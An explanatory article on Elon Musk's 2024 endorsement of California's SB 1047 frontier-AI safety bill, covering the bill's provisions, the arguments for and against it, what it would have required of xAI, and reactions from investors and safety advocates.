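# Elon Musk's 2024 endorsement of California's SB 1047 AI safety bill

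## The bill and the sides taken before Musk spoke

On 26 August 2024, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on X, the social network he owns, that California "should probably pass" SB 1047, a state bill to regulate the largest AI models. Fortune (2024) reported the post the next day. The post surprised people because OpenAI, Google, Meta and most of the venture investors who had taken a position opposed the bill, and because the bill would have applied to Musk's own AI company, xAI.

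Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represented San Francisco in the state Senate, was the author of SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, which in California means that they worked with the author on the bill and campaigned for it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee named them as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. The bill dealt with catastrophes and left problems such as fake pornographic images to other bills. It placed its main duties on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. The legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so it never took effect.

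### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A model made by fine-tuning an existing covered model (training it further on additional data) was also covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) noted in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that no known model had yet used enough computing power to qualify. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency, a state body, could have changed the numbers of operations by regulation, but the dollar amounts could have changed only with inflation.

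The bill's duties were meant to prevent a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered death or damage on the same scale caused by a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition included other harms of comparable severity, but it excluded any harm that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere.

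Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse and build the capability for a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and switching off every copy of the model under the developer's control. It would also have had to adopt a written safety and security protocol that set out its protections, its procedure for testing whether the model or a modified version posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer followed it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state attorney general on request.

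The bill required developers to test a model before release, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. The legal standard throughout was "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence law, which means what a reasonable person would do in the same position. A court would have looked at the quality of the protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar companies, and how thoroughly the developer had investigated the risks.

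Once a model was in use, the bill would have required its developer to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), within 72 hours. A senior officer would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. From 1 January 2026, the developer would also have needed a yearly independent audit and would have had to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

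The bill protected employees from retaliation if they warned the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner about a dangerous model, even one below the size threshold. The same protection covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks.

The attorney general could sue for a civil penalty if a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a court for damages or an injunction, which is an order to stop.

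The bill would also have created two public bodies. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the open-source community, the AI industry and experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, would have approved the Government Operations Agency's regulations. A 14-member consortium would have planned CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, meant to give more people access to computing power. The planning would have started only if a later budget funded it.

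### From February to the August amendments

Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Senate approved it in May by 32 votes to 1, as Local News Matters (2024) reported, and it moved to the Assembly, the lower house. Most of the industry's campaign came after that vote. On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill together with a package of amendments, which Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The main changes were these:

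| Subject | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency |
| Standard of conduct | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" |
| False statements by developers | Penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only for actual harm or an imminent threat |
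| Fine-tuning | No permanent cost threshold | No duties below $10 million |

The amendments also removed a requirement that developers and cloud providers publish uniform prices. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reproduced a statement in which Wiener conceded that the package did not contain everything the critics had asked for. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported a view that the amendments weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly.

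Some parts became stricter. Developers now had to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, rather than send them to the Frontier Model Division as an earlier version required. The final text set audits to begin in 2026, not in 2028 as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed. The attorney general could still seek an injunction before any harm had occurred, so Casey Newton overstated the concession when he wrote in Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

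### The case for the bill

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, endorsed the bill in early August. In a letter with computer scientist Stuart Russell and law professor Lawrence Lessig, quoted by Lovely, they argued that AI could help people attack infrastructure or develop weapons, and that such risks "could emerge within years, rather than decades". They thought these risks were probable enough to justify safety tests and basic precautions now.

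The leading companies had already promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, Wiener made the more modest argument to opponents that SB 1047 spelled out what those promises required and made them law. On this view, companies that intended to keep their promises would lose little.

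Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California, was more concerned with who set the safety standards for AI. She told Lovely that the people then doing so could "fit in a minivan", although their choices affected everyone. Her reason for supporting the bill does not depend on any forecast about weapons, since someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely can still want public rules in place of private ones.

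### The case against it

The opposition was much larger in money and influence. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm known as a16z, set up a website against the bill and urged Californians to write to their representatives. Y Combinator, which funds and trains young startups, organised a letter with more than 130 founders. The Markup (2024) quoted a letter from Meta, which said that the bill would "deter AI innovation", and one from Google, which warned that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. (ThePrint attributed a similar warning to Meta.)

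Prominent researchers also opposed the bill, including Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor. Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's main deep-learning research team, preferred rules against specific abuses such as deepfake pornography. Opposition from leading Democrats was perhaps more awkward for Wiener. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, led a letter from eight California Democrats in Congress asking Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed it, and Fortune (2024) reported that Representative Ro Khanna and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, did too.

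Lofgren objected mainly that the bill came too early. The science of AI safety was "still in its infancy", she wrote, and developers could not reasonably control everything that users did with their products. Newton agreed that the bill was premature, because the models of 2024 had shown no risk of catastrophic harm. That was a fair description of the evidence, but it is a weaker argument against a law that covered only models larger than any then known. In August 2024, neither side could prove its forecast about whether those models would be dangerous.

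**Startups.** Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the fullest case that the bill would burden startups in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, argued that the $100 million threshold gave startups little protection, since many had raised more than that to pay for training. He added that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so the bill would soon reach a large number of them. He wrote that small companies have to hire expensive outside counsel for duties that big companies can give to their "armies of lawyers".

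Most of this argument fails against the final text of the bill. The $100 million threshold applied to the computing cost of one model, and a startup may raise that much without spending it on a single training run. Ramaswamy counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and according to Lovely, no covered model existed yet. Falling prices would not have brought small firms under the bill either, because a model that passed 10^26 operations for less than $100 million was not covered. A young company that spent more than $100 million on one model would have been covered, but it could have afforded a safety plan. Ramaswamy's point about fine-tuning was stronger when he wrote it, two weeks before the amendments added the $10 million minimum.

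The founders' letter made a harsher claim, that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false" and "a scare tactic". The fear had some basis, because the earlier text required developers to file statements under penalty of perjury. But a developer would have committed perjury only by knowingly making a false statement, not by failing to anticipate misuse. After 15 August the bill no longer included the penalty, so the dispute was moot.

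A related charge was regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves established companies at the expense of competitors and the public. Transformer reported that a16z and Y Combinator portrayed the bill as a plan by the market leaders to keep others out. That does not fit how the market leaders behaved, since none of the major AI companies supported the bill as it stood in mid-August and several fought it. The two investors also had closer ties to big technology companies than their talk of "little" firms suggested. Both owned stakes in OpenAI, and Marc Andreessen, a16z's co-founder, sat on Meta's board.

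**Open-source models.** Some developers, especially Meta, publish the weights of their models so that anyone can download and modify them. Li wrote that the shutdown requirement, which critics called a "kill switch", would "devastate the open-source community", because developers can't switch off copies on other people's computers. The final text addresses this objection by limiting the requirement to models that the developer controls.

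Another version of the objection, about developers who publish their models' weights, is harder to dismiss. These developers give up control over what others do with the weights, yet SB 1047 still required them to take reasonable care that modified versions did not cause critical harm, and barred them from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. A coalition letter that R Street, a free-market think tank, published during the campaign predicted a gradual "phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". LeCun said that Meta would survive, but that startups and academic researchers who built on its free models would lose them.

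Calvin replied that a developer was liable only for harm that its own model had caused or materially enabled. If a criminal could have done the same damage just as easily without the model, the developer was not liable. This narrows the risk considerably but does not remove it, because a company unsure how a judge would read "unreasonable" might still have kept its best models closed. Small users of open models had no duties under the bill, which affected them only indirectly, through what Meta and a few others decided to release.

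OpenAI's main objection was that the federal government, rather than California, should regulate AI's national security risks. In a letter to Wiener dated 21 August (OpenAI, 2024), Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, supported the aim of safe development but argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security. He wrote that the federal government has the experts and the intelligence agencies, and that states competing with it for scarce talent would weaken both levels of government. He also argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

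Wiener answered that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He said he too would prefer a strong federal law but did not expect one, since Congress had hardly regulated technology in decades. The bill does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it ties the state's guidance and audit rules to federal standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Kwon therefore had a strong case for preferring federal law but a weaker one for rejecting SB 1047, unless a federal law was actually on its way.

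Ramaswamy raised a constitutional problem that the amendments did not address. Under the Supreme Court's reading of the Commerce Clause, a state may not burden interstate trade out of proportion to the local benefit. SB 1047 defined a "developer" without reference to California, so a Texas company that trained a large enough model met the definition. Supporters read the bill as applying to anyone who did business in California, and concluded that companies would gain nothing by leaving. This broad reach made the threat of an exodus implausible, but it was also the bill's greatest legal weakness. Because the bill was vetoed, no court ruled on whether that reach was constitutional.

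### Anthropic between the camps

Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees with an emphasis on safety, changed its position on the bill during the summer. In its first letter, it declined to support the bill "in its current form" and asked for extensive changes. It wanted the state to let companies decide what their safety plans contained and to hold them liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Some advocates of rules against catastrophic harm from AI had expected Anthropic to welcome the bill and were disappointed.

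On 21 August, the day of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and said the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Amodei thought the bill's greatest benefit would be keeping companies honest about safety. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had safety plans of the kind the bill required, but nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its plan or its test results. He thought serious misuse of AI was possible within one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in that time.

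He still worried that the rules for auditors were ambiguous, that the attorney general could seek injunctions before any harm occurred, and that the whistleblower protections were open to abuse. He called the resulting burdens manageable if the state applied the law with restraint. He blamed part of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who in his view had been slow to take its side effects seriously. Although he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, his letter carries weight because he ran one of the few companies it would have bound and considered the cost of compliance feasible.

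### Why opponents spoke of effective altruism

Much of the dispute over SB 1047 was about who backed it. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, and its donors funded much of the early work on AI safety. In July, Fortune (2024) reported that the Center for AI Safety received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with well-known ties to the movement. Dan Hendrycks, who led the center, also advised xAI. When someone posted a list of EA-affiliated organisations that backed the bill, Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, replied, "EA just doing EA things."

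The remark needed no argument because people in Tan's circle already used the label as a reproach. Many of the bill's loudest critics were investors, founders and writers known as accelerationists, who believe AI should develop as fast as possible. They regarded EA as the source of exaggerated fears of human extinction. The movement had also lost standing because Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor and the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was by then in prison for fraud. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* listed him first among the billionaires behind the AI safety movement.

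The bill's link to EA money was real and helps explain its focus on catastrophe, but EA did not account for the whole coalition. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* claimed that almost all relevant parties outside the EA community opposed the bill, yet the Senate Judiciary Committee recorded labour organisations and technology companies among the bill's supporters. Wiener, Olle and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode Justice, all told Lovely that they were concerned about catastrophes far short of extinction. The bill's definition of critical harm, with its threshold of $500 million in damage, supports their account.

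## What Musk wrote and what the bill would have required of xAI

Musk posted his endorsement on Monday, 26 August 2024, five days after OpenAI and Anthropic sent their letters. The legislative session was in its last week. Quartz reported that the Assembly would vote later that week, followed by a final Senate vote and Newsom's decision on whether to sign. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, reported the Assembly's approval on 28 August. Musk endorsed a bill that the August amendments had already weakened, and his post came too late to shape it.

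OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, endorsed another California bill the same day, AB 3211, which would have required companies to label AI-generated content. TRT World reported that OpenAI's announcement came before Musk's post. San Francisco Mayor Breed sent her letter opposing SB 1047 late that Monday. According to *California AI Bill Attracts Famous Critics, Supporters*, a San Francisco Chronicle article republished by Government Technology, she agreed with the bill's aim but feared unnecessary bureaucracy and wanted more talks first.

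### The wording of the posts

Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* quotes Musk's two-sentence post in full. Musk called the matter "a tough call" that would "make some people upset", but wrote that, "all things considered", he thought California "should probably pass" the bill. He added that he had advocated regulating AI for more than 20 years, just as governments regulate "any product/technology that is a potential risk to the public".

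Musk hedged his endorsement. He left room for doubt with "probably" and conceded with "all things considered" that there were good arguments on the other side, though he did not say which. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, remarked in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* on the contrast with Musk's usual political statements, and took the hedging as a sign of sincerity. It is at least a sign of reluctance, but a person can be reluctant about a position he holds for any reason, so the hedges alone are little evidence of why Musk took it.

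Musk gave no opinion in the post on any provision of the bill, unlike Anthropic in its letter the previous week. His only argument was a comparison of AI with other risky products, which supports regulating AI in general. Someone could accept that argument and still reject SB 1047, as OpenAI did when it asked for federal rules instead.

The comparison is also loose, because governments regulate risky products in very different ways. SpaceX needs a federal licence before it can launch a rocket. Tesla, like other carmakers in the United States, certifies that its own cars meet federal safety standards, and the government can investigate and order a recall if they do not. SB 1047 was closer to the rules for cars. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee stressed in its analysis of the June version that the bill created no licensing regime, and the final version did not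 add one. A developer would have decided for itself whether its model was safe enough to release, and would have answered to the attorney general if it judged carelessly.

Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024) quoted a follow-up post in which Musk wrote, "I'm just being consistent with what I've been saying for 20 years." He acknowledged that the bill he was supporting would bind his own company, writing that xAI's team was "primarily in Palo Alto, so this affects us too". He was also siding with Wiener, a politician he had publicly clashed with over a law on whether schools tell parents about changes in a child's gender identity.

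Some accounts of the endorsement say Musk called the bill a "bitter pill". The phrase comes from the same Business Insider article, which quotes it as Musk's but does not show where he wrote it. It is in neither of the posts the article quotes, and Fox Business, Quartz and TRT World do not include it either. Musk may have used it in a reply to another user, but without the original, "tough call" is safer to quote because it is certainly his and expresses much the same reluctance.

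### Whether xAI took a position

The posts appear to be all that Musk or xAI said publicly about the bill before the Assembly voted. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each set out a position in a letter. There is no known letter or testimony from xAI, and news coverage of the endorsement relied on Musk's posts on X. His representatives did not immediately answer Business Insider's request for comment. In the two posts, Musk did not ask Newsom to sign the bill or say how xAI would comply with it.

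The bill's supporters seem to have understood the endorsement as personal. After the veto, *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* listed the bill's backers, including several AI startups, and separately named Musk and the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin as people who had praised it. In *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, however, a documentary maker who interviewed people on both sides described Musk as "representing xAI". The difference mattered little in practice, because Musk controlled the company and nobody there was likely to contradict him. But his two short posts did not commit xAI to a reading of the bill's provisions the way a formal letter would have.

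xAI did have an indirect link to the bill through Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had set up one of the three sponsoring groups. Fortune (2024) reported in November that Hendrycks had started advising Musk on AI safety when Musk founded xAI in 2023, and that he had played "a big role" in drafting SB 1047. The connection was public well before the endorsement. Quach (2024), in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, had already reported in June that people connected to Musk were backing the bill, and named Hendrycks as one of its chief backers.

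Hendrycks did not do this work on xAI's behalf. *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a biography on the website of the Singapore AI conference SCAI, describes him as an independent adviser to xAI with a symbolic salary of $1 and no equity. The documentary maker believed this connection led Musk to support the bill. That is plausible, since Hendrycks could explain the bill to Musk directly, but the documentary maker's post describes no conversation between them.

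### Why xAI could not have moved away

As its supporters read it, SB 1047 applied to any developer that did business in California, wherever its offices were. That is why it affected xAI, and not, as Musk's follow-up suggests, because the company's staff worked in Palo Alto.

xAI was itself a good example of why this mattered. Its largest computers were in Memphis, Tennessee, so it was going to train its models outside California in any case. If the bill had depended on where the chips were, xAI would have escaped it without moving anyone. If it had depended on the address of the headquarters, xAI could have escaped by registering a new one in Texas. Neither step would have helped as long as xAI offered its chatbot, Grok, to people in California. To get out of the bill's reach, it would have had to give up those customers, including the Californian users of X, where Musk distributed Grok.

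The Palo Alto office probably mattered for one part of the bill, its whistleblower protections, because state labour law normally covers people who work in the state. xAI stayed there. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2025) addressed a letter to the company at Page Mill Road in Palo Alto the following February, about Musk's conflicts of interest.

### How soon a model from xAI would have qualified

In August 2024, xAI was a year old and well funded but behind its main rivals. Fortune (2024) reported in May that investors had put $6 billion into the company, although Grok did not yet rank with the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. One of those investors was Andreessen Horowitz, which was campaigning against SB 1047 that summer. Hetzner (2024) noted in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* that xAI had just opened its computing cluster in Memphis.

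PC Gamer's *Musk saying game on to AI and creating a baby Grok* says the cluster has 100,000 chips. The article calls them H20s, slower chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. This is almost certainly an error for H100s, the standard chips for training large models at the time.

No model known in August 2024 was large enough to be covered by the bill, so xAI would have had no duties as a developer on the day Musk posted. A rough calculation shows how quickly that could have changed. Suppose xAI used all 100,000 of its H100 chips to train one model. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 percent of that speed. The bill valued computing power at average cloud prices, even for a company with its own cluster, so assume also that each H100 cost $2 an hour.

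The cluster's speed would then be

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.

At that speed it would reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. That would take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $139 million at $2 each. The model would pass both of the bill's thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, within a month.

The result depends on the assumptions, but not very much:

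| Assumption | Days to reach 10^26 operations | Cost at that point |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 29 | $139 million |
| 20,000 chips on the model, not 100,000 | 145 | $139 million |
| 30 percent of full speed | 39 | $185 million |
| 60 percent of full speed | 19 | $93 million |
| $1.40 per chip-hour | 29 | $97 million |

Training on a smaller cluster takes longer but costs the same, because it needs the same number of chip-hours. With very efficient training or cheap chips, the cost at 10^26 operations falls just below $100 million, and the bill would not yet apply. To stay exempt, xAI would have had to stop training about there. With chips running at 60 percent of full speed, another 8 percent of training would have brought the model under the bill.

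xAI did not stop there. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power used to train AI models, estimated in June 2025 that Grok 3 had taken about 4.6 × 10^26 operations. xAI released that model in February 2025, less than six months after Musk's post. On the assumptions above, its training would have taken the cluster 133 days and cost about $640 million at cloud prices. Even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of two, Grok 3 would have been a covered model.

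If Newsom had signed the bill in September 2024, it would have taken effect on 1 January 2025. xAI must have started training Grok 3 in 2024, because training on that scale would have taken more than two months even on a cluster twice as large. The bill's pre-training duties might therefore not have applied to Grok 3, though they would have applied to its successors. The pre-release duties would have applied to Grok 3, since xAI released it after 1 January 2025.

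### What xAI would have owed

For any model trained entirely after the bill took effect, xAI would have had to meet all of the bill's requirements, including writing a safety and security protocol before training, testing the model before release, and undergoing yearly outside audits from 2026. It would also have had to be able to shut down every copy it controlled, both in Memphis and wherever it ran Grok for users.

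xAI had published little that would have met these requirements. Unlike Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, it had no written safety plan in August 2024, and it was not among the companies that had made the White House promises of 2023. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) observed in the week of the endorsement that Musk's AI projects had gone ahead "often with fewer safeguards than rivals".

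xAI had, however, made a promise of its own. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, it was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework was to define the level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company was not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. This is close to what SB 1047 asked for in a protocol. The bill would have turned xAI's voluntary promise into a legal duty and added outside audits and penalties.

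The work would have been manageable for a company with $6 billion in new funding. xAI would have needed staff to write the protocol and run the tests, and it could have borrowed a good deal from its rivals' published plans. The fines would also have been modest relative to that funding. For the model in the example, the maximum civil penalty would have been about $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for a later one. For a model the size of Grok 3, the maximums would have been about $64 million and $192 million, the larger of which is about 3 percent of what xAI had raised in May.

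Delay was probably the greater risk for xAI. The company was trying to catch up with competitors that had started years earlier, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release that posed an imminent danger to the public. Its rivals would have faced the same rule, but they already had safety plans and people experienced in testing models against those plans, and in August 2024 xAI had less of both.

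## How safety advocates and accelerationist investors reacted

Musk had predicted that his post would "make some people upset", and within a day it had upset several investors and founders. Most reactions were short posts on X. The bill's supporters were pleased, although some did not fully trust Musk. Its opponents focused more on what he stood to gain from the bill than on whether he was right about it.

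### Welcome and unease among the bill's supporters

Wiener had good reason to welcome Musk's endorsement, but news coverage at the time recorded no reply from him to Musk. He did respond to Mayor Breed, who sent a letter opposing the bill the same evening. In the remarks Government Technology published, he called SB 1047 "pro-innovation, pro-safety" and pointed to its "broad support", but did not mention Musk. Wiener may have seen little use in praising Musk to Democratic colleagues, because Musk had endorsed Donald Trump for president in July.

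On 30 September, the day after the veto, Grimes (2024), in *Elon Musk on California's Flagrant Sen. Scott Wiener*, quoted Musk as calling Wiener "an utter scumbag" in response to a photograph of Wiener at a San Francisco street fair for the leather and kink communities. Grimes wrote for the California Globe, a conservative site that plainly dislikes Wiener. If the quotation is accurate, Musk supported the bill despite disliking its author, so his post was unlikely to have been a political favour to Wiener.

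The warmest welcome came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog has many readers among people worried about AI. After the veto he published an account of the campaign, based largely on anonymous sources who had worked for the bill. He wrote that Musk's endorsement had excited him more than any other. Opponents in Silicon Valley had portrayed SB 1047 as the work of meddling Democrats trying to crush progress. Alexander thought Musk was the perfect person to rebut that charge, because he built rockets and electric cars and disliked that kind of Democrat as much as the bill's opponents did.

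This is a good argument about how the bill looked to outsiders. A legislator or voter who knew nothing about AI could reasonably conclude that a bill Musk supported was not an attack on technology. The argument was less persuasive to the people who had called it one. They concluded that Musk had a hidden motive, not that the bill was friendlier to progress than they had thought. Alexander described the same habit elsewhere in the dispute, when opponents kept calling the bill a plot by the big AI companies after OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed it.

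Other supporters cared more about party politics. Sam D'Amico, who runs the stove maker Impulse Labs, thought it good that the issue had no clear partisan slant yet. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill, also liked that AI policy had put Pelosi and the accelerationists on one side and Musk and Wiener on the other. Mowshowitz agreed with both and urged people in either camp to keep the issue non-partisan, because he thought both sides would lose if AI became a party question.

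Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street complained that Musk was making it easier for Trump's supporters to favour what Thierer called extreme AI regulation, and that this would be "horrible over the long haul". He and Mowshowitz agreed that the endorsement might make it more acceptable for conservatives to support AI safety rules, and disagreed only about whether that was welcome.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, congratulated the bill's drafters and critics and wrote that Musk seemed to have actually read the bill. Musk may have read it, but nothing in the post shows that he did. Critch seems to have inferred it because Musk reached the conclusion Critch thought a careful reader would reach.

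Some supporters mentioned Musk with less enthusiasm. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked on safety at OpenAI, defended the bill on his blog although OpenAI opposed it. *In Support of SB 1047* listed Hinton, Bengio and Russell as supporters and then added Musk, "for whatever that's worth". Aaronson did not explain the aside, but it suggests that he did not expect Musk's name to persuade his readers.

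A reader who commented under Mowshowitz's post argued that if Musk really thought good AI regulation important, he would not support a presidential candidate who would weaken the federal government's ability to do anything new and complicated. The reader also objected that the candidate's running mate, the former venture capitalist J. D. Vance, was an accelerationist, and argued that Musk would not support such a ticket if he cared about regulation. Without accusing Musk of lying, the reader said Musk had picked up one sound idea about AI risk more than ten years earlier and never reconciled it with his other opinions.

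The objection has some merit. As Hetzner pointed out, the only American rules aimed at the largest AI models came from an executive order by President Biden, which the next president could easily undo. The July 2024 Republican platform promised to do so. Quach had reported in June that the California bill was partly motivated by fear of a Trump victory, yet Musk was supporting both the bill and Trump.

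Musk's choice of Trump shows that AI regulation was not important enough to him to decide his vote, so supporters who hoped he would fight for it had reason to be cautious. It does not prove that he was insincere about the bill. He also had strong views on immigration, free speech and government spending, and he may have believed he could change Trump's mind about AI.

### The three charges against Musk

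Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and one of the bill's most active opponents, suggested that Musk wanted to hurt competitors. Musk had announced in July that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, and Casado described his plan as two steps, "Move out of California" and then "Support legislation that'll hurt California". He added, "Well played Mr. Musk." Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped found the accelerationist movement e/acc and runs a computer hardware startup, made the same argument under his online name, Beff Jezos.

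Ari Paul, founder of the cryptocurrency investment firm BlockTower Capital, was blunter. In a 27 August post, which Binance (2024) reproduced on its news feed, he told Musk, "You finished the data center and now want a regulatory moat". Investors use "moat" to mean anything that keeps competitors away from a profitable business. Paul thought Musk wanted to charge high prices without competition and had dropped his principles as soon as the "grift" was ready.

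Casado and Paul both accused Musk of self-interest. Casado said the bill would hurt companies in California but not Musk, who had left the state. Paul thought Musk was safe because he had already built what he needed, and that newcomers anywhere would suffer. The bill's text weakens both arguments, because xAI could not have escaped the bill by moving away or by finishing its data centre first.

Bindu Reddy, the chief executive of the AI company Abacus.AI, asked why Musk would support a bill that she thought would "materially hurt xAI". She expected SB 1047 to damage open-source AI, and she was fairly sure that Grok-2, xAI's newest model, could not have caught up with the best models without open-source models and techniques. Einar Vollset, a co-founder of the startup fund TinySeed, shared her worry about open-source models, according to Binance.

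Reddy's question is the right one to put to Paul, because if the bill would have hurt xAI, it was a strange way to protect the company from competition. Both views could be true if the bill would have hurt xAI's rivals more, but Paul did not try to show that it would have.

Reddy also argued that it was too early to pass a law when nobody understood exactly how AI could be dangerous. This was one of the few replies to Musk about the bill itself. But it is not a strong objection, because testing models before release is one of the main ways to find out how they can be dangerous.

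One criticism was that Musk had no business trusting the government, least of all California's. Thierer wrote that one had to appreciate the "chutzpah" of a man who had spent ten years evading the federal road safety agency's rules on self-driving cars and now called himself a long-time advocate of AI safety. Musk had invited the remark by comparing AI with other risky products. Mowshowitz rejected most of the attacks on Musk but thought this one was not entirely unfair, given what Musk usually said about government and California.

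Musk was not necessarily contradicting himself, since someone can resist a particular regulator and still think that another industry needs rules. The charge of contradiction is also hard to reconcile with the accusation of cunning. A man who distrusted California's government, and who was moving two companies out of the state partly because of its laws, would not normally want to give its attorney general power over his newest one. The endorsement is therefore harder to explain as habit or ideology, but either real fear of AI or a strong wish to restrain rivals could have outweighed his distrust.

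Thierer also accused Musk of hypocrisy for calling AI a threat to humanity's existence while hiring many AI engineers. Axios made a milder version of the point on 28 August, noting that Musk had called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023 but had gone ahead with his own projects. It suggested that he might have wanted more than regulation. Mowshowitz, who believed that Musk was sincere, called the criticism "a pretty great point".

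Musk's decision to build AI was the one thing that a leading supporter of the bill and a leading critic of Musk both held against him. It is a serious criticism of his conduct and judgement, but a weaker argument against his endorsement of SB 1047. Someone who thinks a race to build AI is dangerous, but expects others to race whatever he does, has a good reason to want a law that binds everyone, including himself.

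### Why Anthropic was treated more harshly

Anthropic had taken a more cautious position than Musk but drew a harsher reaction. The company leaned in favour of the bill in its letter of 21 August, but Fortune (2024) later reported that it had declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version. One prominent opponent called for a boycott of Anthropic and accused it of being behind the bill, in a post that received more than 600,000 views. The accusation was hard to reconcile with the company's first letter, in which it had declined to support the bill.

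Garry Tan of Y Combinator warned Anthropic that its API customers would notice how "decelerationist" the company was. Many of the startups Y Combinator funds are API customers, meaning they pay to use a company's models in their own products. Mowshowitz read the remark as a threat meant to silence dissent. Even Brian Chau, an accelerationist who campaigned against the bill, was uncomfortable with the hostility. He warned of a "purity spiral", in which members of a group compete to be the strictest and punish anyone who shows the slightest doubt.

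None of the known replies to Musk threatened his business in this way. Casado mocked him and Paul called him a grifter, but neither urged people to stop using Grok or X. Musk's standing probably helped, since accelerationists admired him as the most successful builder of their time. He also had closer ties to the bill's richest opponents than Anthropic did. Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, supported Trump, as Musk did, and the firm had invested in xAI that spring, so its partners had little reason to call for a boycott.

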